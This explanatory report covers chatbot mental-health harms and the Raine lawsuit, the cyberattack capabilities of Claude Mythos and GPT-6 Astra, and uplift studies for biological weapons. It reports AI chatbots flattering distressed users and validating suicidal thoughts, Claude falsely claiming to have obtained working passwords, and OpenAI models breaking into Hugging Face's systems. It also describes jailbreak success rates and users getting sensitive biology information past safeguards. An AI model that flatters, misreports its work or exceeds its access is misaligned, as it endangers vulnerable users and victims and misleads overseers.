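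Critics also blame the business model, because a company that wants people to keep using its product has a reason to keep them talking. But OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," and added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT*.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how people become attached to chatbots in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model to make it friendlier or colder, then had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to four points by the end. People with friendly versions still felt sadder when conversations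 ended than people with colder ones did. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

The friendly versions had no measurable effect on mental health. Chatbots also aren't uniquely habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

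### From press reports to product changes

Journalists exposed the problem before regulators acted. Press reports of delusional spirals went from few to many in the summer of 2025, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). That August, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and it began reminding people to take breaks in long sessions.

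Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found months of his conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and offered to draft a suicide note, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). That day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases". About a week later, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*). The controls now include safety notifications to parents.

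In October 2025, OpenAI reported how an updated GPT-5 performed on deliberately difficult conversations. The table's middle columns show how often automated graders judged its replies acceptable. The last column shows how much less often clinicians judged its replies bad, compared with GPT-4o's.

| Topic | GPT-5 in August | GPT-5 in October | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
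| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI defined what counted as a good reply, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the rise from 27% to 92% in about ten weeks suggests the problem was fairly easy to fix once the company measured it. Until then, its standard pre-release tests had covered suicide and self-harm but not psychosis or emotional reliance.

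Independent testing also found a less complete improvement. Kirgis and colleagues had another AI model play a troubled user in 20-message conversations. In the ordinary chat app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back. One version that OpenAI offers to software developers reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart, so an outside audit can quickly go out of date.

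In May 2026, OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes that let ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), other changes made at the same time improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI didn't give a starting rate, so this could mean an increase from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

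### What the Raine family has to prove

The Raines are suing OpenAI under product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries from defective products. In California, a family suing over a defective design has to prove that the company supplied a product, that its design was defective, that the defect was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and that the victim used the product in a way the company could have foreseen. This liability is "strict", so the family doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. The Raines also claim that OpenAI failed to warn users and was negligent, and the negligence claims do require proof of carelessness.

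Courts developed these rules for objects such as cars and ladders, and the law firm Tyson & Mendes says the case is apparently the first to test whether a generative AI chatbot can count as a product under them. If it can, the Raines can show a defect by arguing either that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Evidence of a safer design would help them, and they allege that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

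OpenAI's defence is mainly that ChatGPT did not cause the death, which the company called a tragedy (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company says the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The family's lawyers say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Both counts can be right, since advice to seek help may mention suicide. OpenAI also argues that Adam misused the product (Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). That argument will be harder to make about later deaths, now that OpenAI has estimated how many users talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

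Even if chatbots do raise the risk of suicide, statistics alone might not prove that one caused a particular death. Suppose chatbots raised users' risk by 30%. Of every 130 suicides among users, 100 would have happened anyway, so the chance that a chatbot caused any particular one would be 23%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%. But the Raines have a nearly complete record of the chatbot's messages to their son, and few families suing over cigarettes or medicines have had comparable evidence.

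### The states and the Federal Trade Commission

State governments can avoid much of this problem. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October. The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Under consumer protection law, the states can try to prove that this claim was misleading without proving what caused any one death. A frontier safety law like California's would not help them much because of its single-incident rule.

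The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without properly checking users' ages. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values (Report, 2026, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading, age-specific protections" and that half of the teenagers who use ChatGPT for conversation take a break when reminded (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*).

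The Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, began its own investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. By mid-October it had subpoenaed both, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Most of the incidents that drew attention to the companies involved AI agents hacking into websites, so the investigation may do little for distressed users.

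### How long correction took

Ordinary institutions reacted much faster to chatbots than they did to social media. Instagram launched in 2010, and most American states waited until 2023 to sue its owner, Meta, over harm to young people. Meta reached a settlement in August 2026. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and faced its first state lawsuit three and a half years later. The states saved time by reusing arguments they had developed against Meta. But ChatGPT gained 800 million weekly users in its first three years, so even a shorter delay could expose many people to harm.

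OpenAI responded much faster to the flattering GPT-4o update than to Adam Raine's death. Anyone who opened the app could see the problem with the update, and OpenAI started to withdraw it after three days. Raine's conversations were visible only to him and, in principle, to OpenAI. His parents allege that the company's systems detected how serious the conversations were but never ended them, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI promised parental controls nearly five months after his death. Ordinary means produced a correction only after people had died, although the company could have measured the problem earlier using records it already had.

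### More capable and more personal chatbots

Greater capability doesn't obviously make this harm worse. A better model can recognise distress sooner, and the newer models in these tests generally behaved better. Memory has mixed effects. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, and the memory had little effect on attachment. OpenAI's safety summaries use a limited form of memory to protect people.

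Friendliness is a bigger concern. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. In the trial, people became most attached to a moderately friendly chatbot. The typical 2025 model was slightly less friendly than that, so companies could increase attachment by making their chatbots a little warmer. The trial covered the general population and lasted only a month, so it can't show how such a chatbot would affect someone in crisis over a year.

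A bad update can also make a gradual harm increase suddenly. If the April 2025 update had reached all 500 million users and raised the share showing suicidal intent from 0.15% to 0.20%, another 250,000 people would have shown suicidal intent in a single week. OpenAI could reverse that update because it runs ChatGPT on its own computers.

An AI company has less control over apps that other companies build on its models than over its own apps. Cantor and colleagues sent suicide-related questions to five companies' models, through their public apps and through the direct access they sell to developers. The public apps directly answered 4.6% of the most dangerous questions, compared with 24.8% through developer access, where the researchers added no safeguards. A companion app built on an open-weight model would be even harder to correct.

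## Cyberattacks

A company cannot recall an open-weight model, which matters more when the people using it intend harm, as computer criminals do. But societies had dealt with computer crime for decades before AI could help people commit it, and they had some success in controlling it.

In January 2003, SQL Slammer, a worm that copied itself from one computer to the next, reached nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet in under ten minutes. Jason Healey, now a researcher at Columbia University, worked on security at an investment bank that had to cut itself off from the internet for a week. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) cites an estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion (in 2025 dollars) in losses between 1999 and 2004.

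Security improved after customers and policymakers pushed Microsoft, whose insecure software the worms had exploited, to take 8,500 employees off new Windows features for two months and retrain them to write secure code. A security industry grew up to defend against the remaining threats. Spies and criminals came to depend more on deceiving people, which is slower than releasing a worm. AI could make today's crimes cheaper to commit, or it could bring back the conditions of 2003, when a single flaw could expose a large part of the internet at once.

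### From drafting emails to running attacks

At first, AI mostly saved criminals time by writing pieces of malicious code and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. People could already write both, so the added risk came mainly from greater volume.

During 2025 AI took over more of the work of hacking. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron collected that year's cases in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security. In June the AI company XBOW reached the top of the American leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, after submitting more than 1,000 new ones in a few months. In July Ukrainian officials found Russian malware that used a language model to generate commands during an attack. In August Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to break into networks and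 choose which data to steal and how much money to demand.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a larger case, in which it said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work and people making a few important decisions. Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets, although the spying itself is of a familiar kind.

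### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities. The company gave it to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before the technology became widely available.

Britain's AI Security Institute described its tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

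These results show how steady progress on single steps can produce a sudden gain on a whole task. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, just over a third more than the 16 completed by the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, but complete takeovers went from none to three in ten attempts. A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising per-step reliability from about 96% to 98% would be enough to double the success rate. With only ten attempts, some of the improvement may be luck. But the newer version also solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

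The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders and lacked some common defensive tools. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

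That still leaves plenty of real targets, since many hospitals and city governments can't afford full-time security staff. The test also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker who can pay for more tokens might therefore get further with the same model.

### How many flaws did Mythos find in Firefox?

Mozilla let Anthropic's models search its Firefox browser for security flaws. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports in two weeks. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs (public identifiers for known security flaws) for them and rated 14 of the flaws as highly severe, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Claude Mythos then seemed to do far better. By Mozilla's count, Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had identified.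 Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* called that "an extraordinary number".

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* pointed out that Mozilla's official notice for Firefox 150 listed more than 40 CVEs but credited only three to Claude. Many of the 271 vulnerabilities were therefore probably too minor to need a public identifier. Mozilla also said an elite human researcher could have found every one of the 271.

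The objection about CVEs is right that the 271 flaws shouldn't be seen as 271 separate ways into a user's computer. But three CVEs is a poor measure too, because it would mean that Mythos did much worse than Opus 4.6, which contradicts the British tests. The number of CVEs depends partly on how Mozilla groups and credits its fixes, and Mozilla often puts several memory errors under one identifier. Elite researchers could have found these flaws, but they hadn't reported them, and there are few researchers that skilled.

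The quality of the reports had also improved. Mozilla recalls in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that only months earlier, open-source projects knew AI bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop", easy to produce but slow to check. By April, Mozilla was writing in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". A zero-day is a flaw attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it.

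Firefox is a favourable case, however. Mozilla has its own security team, and most copies of the browser update themselves.

### Finding, fixing and installing

A software flaw stays dangerous until somebody finds it, the software's maker writes a fix, and the organisations that use the software install the fix. An attacker has to find the flaw, or read about it, and exploit it before the fix is installed. Whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more (the offence–defence balance) therefore depends on which of these stages it speeds up.

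So far AI has helped most with finding and exploiting software flaws. Healey writes that five years ago about ten months passed between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack using it. The gap is now three hours, while organisations take 243 days on average to install a fix. If they were equally slow five years ago, the average organisation installed the fix about two months before the first attack. Now it is exposed for about eight months, although the first attack may be aimed at someone else.

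Suppose a hospital runs software with 500 serious flaws that nobody has found yet. Researchers find ten a year, the software makers fix and announce each one immediately, and the hospital takes 243 days to install each fix. AI then makes discovery ten times faster and changes nothing else.

| | Before | Discovery ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws found each year | 10 | 100 |
| Days to install each fix | 243 | 243 |
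| Publicly known flaws open at any time | about 7 | about 67 |
| Years until researchers have found all 500 | 50 | 5 |

The hospital now has about 67 publicly known, unpatched flaws in its systems instead of seven, and an attacker may need only one. Each flaw still stays open for 243 days, so the total exposure to known flaws is the same as before, but it occurs over about five years instead of 50. After that, the software has hardly any serious flaws left. If AI also made installing patches ten times faster, the hospital would have about seven open flaws at a time, and the software would still have hardly any serious flaws left after about five years.

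The example leaves out some things that favour defenders. During the 50 slow years, spies could have found and used flaws that the researchers hadn't reached. New versions of software also bring new flaws. If they add 20 a year, researchers who find ten a year will never catch up, but researchers who find 100 will.

It also leaves out that installation would probably slow down, which favours attackers. The hospital's staff have to check that a fix doesn't break other equipment before installing it, and they would now have ten times as many fixes to check. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has advised security teams to prepare for burnout.

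### Who gains, and when

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. He argues this in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. The post gives his own opinion, though OpenAI sells tools that defenders would use.

Barak argues that software is insecure now because companies have a direct incentive to add features, while a security flaw costs them nothing until somebody exploits it. Even then, other people often bear the cost. The computer scientist Donald Knuth froze the features of his typesetting program TeX in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, and few bugs now remain. If AI makes programming almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between features and fixes. In the longer term, AI could help prove mathematically that widely used programs behave as intended.

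Barak's argument about small organisations applies to the slow stage in the hospital example. He thinks AI agents could install updates and watch for suspicious activity around the clock, even for a charity or a small business. People and AI agents will both fall for tricks, but they tend to fall for different ones, so the two together could be safer than either alone.

The point about cost is only partly convincing. Cheaper programming also makes new features cheaper to add, and more code usually means more flaws. A company that doesn't pay for its customers' losses still has little reason to spend its savings on security.

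Barak accepts that attackers may gain in the short run because they may adopt AI sooner. Healey thinks there could be "years of hell" before any victory for defenders. He expects the early benefits to go to the "security one percent", the organisations with big budgets and experienced staff, and to customers of the large AI companies and platforms. Factory controls, medical devices, satellites and home routers mostly fall outside that protection. Countries without large AI companies would have to rely on American or Chinese ones, and Healey warns that politics could interrupt the service. The American government had recently forced a brief shutdown of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

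Healey expects that stealing particular information from a careful target will remain difficult even with AI, because the attacker must stay hidden for months.

Schneier worries more about who will be able to attack. In the 2025 essay, he and his co-authors wrote that attackers had long had the advantage and that AI might make it complete, though they also described a possible future in which networks find and repair their own flaws. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, he argues that AI lets people do things they have no skill in. People who spend years learning a dangerous profession usually absorb its ethics along the way, which is one reason murderous doctors are rare. Someone who gets the ability from a chatbot misses that ethical training.

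Schneier doesn't think developers can solve this by making models that repair flaws but can't exploit them, because both tasks require the same knowledge. He wants defenders to use AI in every part of their work, as does Barak. Healey calls a lasting victory for defenders speculative, while Barak thinks it probable. The hospital example suggests that Healey is right about the next few years, since nobody has yet shown that AI makes installation much faster across ordinary organisations. Barak may well be right about the years after that.

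### From the Astra finding to its release

OpenAI released its Astra model 27 days after it began to suspect the model was dangerous. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself. The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, protected its weights more strongly, and began monitoring its reasoning wherever it worked as an agent. It also said that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model.

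OpenAI always intended to release Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that many tasks involving its Astra model were still on hold until the company could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety research first. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI was also recovering from a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused some training as a result.

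In OpenAI's tests, Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known security flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

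One of those safeguards was training the model to refuse. In tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick's chance of working were independent of the others, someone who tried 20 would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added automatic filters, investigations of suspicious accounts and stricter refusals for users it considers risky.

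OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and published its *Safety overview* (2026) the same day. At launch the model would help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to admit more defenders later. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work. This is a practical consequence of Schneier's point about shared knowledge, because a filter that stops an attacker will sometimes stop a defender asking nearly the same question.

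### What a lag of six or seven months is worth

Nobody can enforce such limits on an open-weight model, because the people who download it can remove its safeguards. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Astra will be available by about March or April 2027.

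Schneier wrote in July that small open models, especially several working together, were already as good as the leading ones. Epoch AI's estimate of a half-year gap suggests that he was exaggerating, but a gap that short supports his broader view that guardrails only delay misuse.

The lag between closed and downloadable models helps defenders who act quickly. Suppose a new closed model finds a serious flaw on the day of its release, and the software's maker publishes a fix immediately. An organisation that installs fixes within 30 days will be safe about five or six months before a downloadable model can find the same flaw. The average organisation takes 243 days, so it will remain exposed for one to two months after a downloadable model can find the flaw. Many old medical devices and home routers will never get a fix, so they will remain vulnerable however long the lag is.

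Giving defenders early access to a model is more valuable than keeping it secret for the same period. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos to look for flaws while most attackers had nothing comparable. Choosing the partners is difficult. A large software company is an obvious choice because its fixes protect millions of customers, but the organisations slowest to install those fixes are unlikely to be chosen.

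### Everyday losses and linked failures

Most cybercrime causes separate losses, which insurers know how to price. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, and each has a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 200 claims a year, and between about 170 and 230 in 19 years out of 20. A premium of $20,000 per customer covers the average cost, before expenses and profit.

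If all 10,000 customers rely on the same software, and a flaw in it lets somebody attack them all once every 50 years on average, the average cost is the same. But in the year of an attack, the insurer owes $10 billion, 50 times its annual premiums.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think markets have kept everyday cyber losses manageable but underprice rare, linked failures, partly because much of the damage falls on people who had no say in the security decisions. They also complain that cybersecurity, unlike finance and public health, has no tradition of modelling catastrophes. Narayanan was teaching Princeton students five years ago that a chain of failures could take down essentially the whole internet for an extended period.

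In 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London warned that cyber losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb, and it limits cover for severe state-backed attacks. This exclusion protects insurers from bankruptcy but leaves their customers, and probably governments, to pay for the worst cases. Because nobody collects a premium for the risk, companies also have less financial reason to reduce it.

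AI has affected both kinds of loss. Healey cites figures showing that several measures of the frequency and severity of cybercrime have roughly doubled since 2025. The increase is serious, but it still consists of separate crimes that police, banks and insurers recognise. Such figures can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

The high cost of attacks used to help protect against linked failures, and AI has removed part of that protection. Mozilla traditionally aimed to make attacks on Firefox so expensive that only organisations with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Healey reports that Mythos, working from flaws that were already public, produced eight different working exploits within hours for well under $20,000. Finding new flaws in well-protected software is harder, but Astra has done that too. An ability that once belonged to rich governments and a few elite researchers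 could therefore spread to many more people, which is the strongest reason to think cyber risk has changed in kind. The SQL Slammer worm did nothing except flood networks with traffic, and the damage it caused was an accident of its scale. A modern equivalent could come from someone who wanted to destroy data.

### Early access for the American government

President Trump responded to the new models with an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.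 The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence or any other approval.

An earlier outline of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), which described the final version as more favourable to industry. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the companies had agreed to.

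On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing". At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

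Early access mainly helps the government find flaws sooner. A thirty-day preview is about an eighth of the time the average organisation takes to install a fix, so by itself it would do little for the hospital with 67 open flaws. Other parts of the June order address that delay more directly. Trump told the Treasury and other departments to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. He also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. A rural hospital would benefit most if that help included someone to install the fixes.

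## Biological weapons

Police and insurers have thousands of cybercrime cases a year to learn from, but almost no biological attacks. Successful attacks are exceedingly rare, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, partly because hardly anyone wants to commit one, and the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources.

Biological weapons are the standard example of a step-function risk. A germ that spreads from person to person could kill millions, even if only one person released it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will give "malicious (but otherwise average) people" the expertise they lack. The danger would then come mainly from more people being able to attempt an attack.

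### From intent to release

A biological attack requires intent, knowledge, materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the agent. AI could help most with knowledge. Early sceptics argued that chatbots only repeated what a search engine could find, but Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, told Transformer that getting all the information in one answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing.

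AI has less influence over the rest of the chain. A model can list materials, but a supplier still has to sell them. It can suggest why an experiment failed, but the person running the experiment still needs manual skill. Release is largely a physical engineering problem. Intent might change a little if an easier method tempts people who would otherwise have given up.

Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* applies the arithmetic of the 20-step task to this chain. A plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time. If AI raised two of the steps to 90%, the plan would succeed 2.5% of the time. This supports Olvera's view that help with some steps leaves the overall odds extremely low, but the chance of success would still have roughly tripled, which matters if many people try. If AI raised all seven steps to 90%, the plan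 would succeed 48% of the time.

### Ten times as many capable people

Suppose 10,000 people in the world are capable of a biological attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying one out successfully in a given year. The table shows what happens if only the number of capable people rises.

| Capable people | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
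| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | more than 99.9% |

If ten times as many people could carry out a biological attack, the expected rate would rise from one attack a century to one a decade, even though each person would still almost certainly never commit one.

The newly capable people may be more or less likely to attack than the original experts. Bruce Schneier has argued about hacking that people absorb a profession's ethics while they learn its skills, and this would apply to biology too. If the 90,000 newcomers were three times as likely to attack as the original experts, the expected number of attacks would be 0.28 a year instead of 0.1. If they were a third as likely, it would be 0.04. Nobody knows the real figures, but any of these would be a large increase on 0.01.

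Expected attacks rise in proportion to the number of people capable of carrying one out, so they can jump suddenly only if that number does. Far more people have a biology degree than have years of experience with viruses. A model that raised biology graduates to the level of experienced virologists would add many capable people at once, even if it were only slightly better than the previous model.

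### Written plans, 2024 and 2025

Researchers try to detect such a change by measuring uplift, which is how much access to a model improves people's performance at a task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance with ordinary tools such as search engines, so a ratio of one means the model gives no improvement over those tools.

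Two studies from early 2024 found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had small teams plan attacks, some with a language model and the others with only the internet. Experts who judged the plans found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two sets were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving half of each group GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 answered more accurately, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

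These studies could have detected a large improvement in written work from the models of that time. They weren't good at detecting moderate gains, and they couldn't show whether anyone could carry out a plan. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a safety study should reverse the usual priorities of social science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. To support a claim of safety, researchers should show that the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance, which is harder than failing to find an effect. They also criticise earlier company studies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, for small samples and missing comparison groups.

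Anthropic's 2025 trial, which gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, found a bigger difference. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. But these were still written plans, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, such as eight to ten people. In groups that small, one unusually good participant can noticeably change the average.

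### Why Anthropic acted without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so the company "could not rule out" the need for the stronger safeguards. Some outside testers had also reported that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic released the weaker Sonnet 4 under the ordinary standard, ASL-2.

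Anthropic's policy required the company to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below one (Anthropic). The company also wanted to practice using the stronger safeguards before they became essential, and it reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

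The decision makes sense because going without safeguards could contribute to an epidemic that nobody can reverse. If the safeguards prove unnecessary, they will have slowed the service and blocked some legitimate questions, but the company can switch them off later.

Showing that a model is below a danger threshold has also become harder. Companies used to cite biology tests on which experts beat their models, which was good evidence that the models couldn't help someone build a weapon. But on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about failed experiments, leading experts averaged 22% and the latest models score 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A high score doesn't prove that a model could help build a weapon, but it removes that earlier reassurance. Laboratory trials would be more informative, but they take too long to fit between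 the end of a model's training and its release.

The main ASL-3 safeguard is a set of separate models that read users' requests and Claude's replies and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop long, step-by-step assistance more than single facts anyone can look up. It also pays outsiders who find reliable ways around the filters, and exempts some vetted organisations that need the information for legitimate work. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, protect the model's weights from theft.

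OpenAI and Google took similar precautions in 2025, and OpenAI began treating its most capable models as High in biology that July. Anthropic still tightens safeguards as its models improve. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) quotes a notice in Claude Opus 5.5 saying that the model is more capable and has stronger safeguards "as a result".

### Novices at the laboratory bench

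Two studies published in February 2026 tested novices with mid-2025 models and got very different results. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with AI did better than the experts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could have. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

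*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without a teacher on safe tasks that stand in for the stages of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

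This null result is weaker evidence than it looks because so few people succeeded. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase from about 7% to 12%. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large uplift for novices, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

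Hong and colleagues also found signs of progress that the final success rates don't show. They tracked 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher success rate at 21 of them. As in the 20-step task, gains at individual steps can come well before gains in completing the whole task.

### Experts and newer models

A trial with novices provides little evidence about people who already have training, because a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies.

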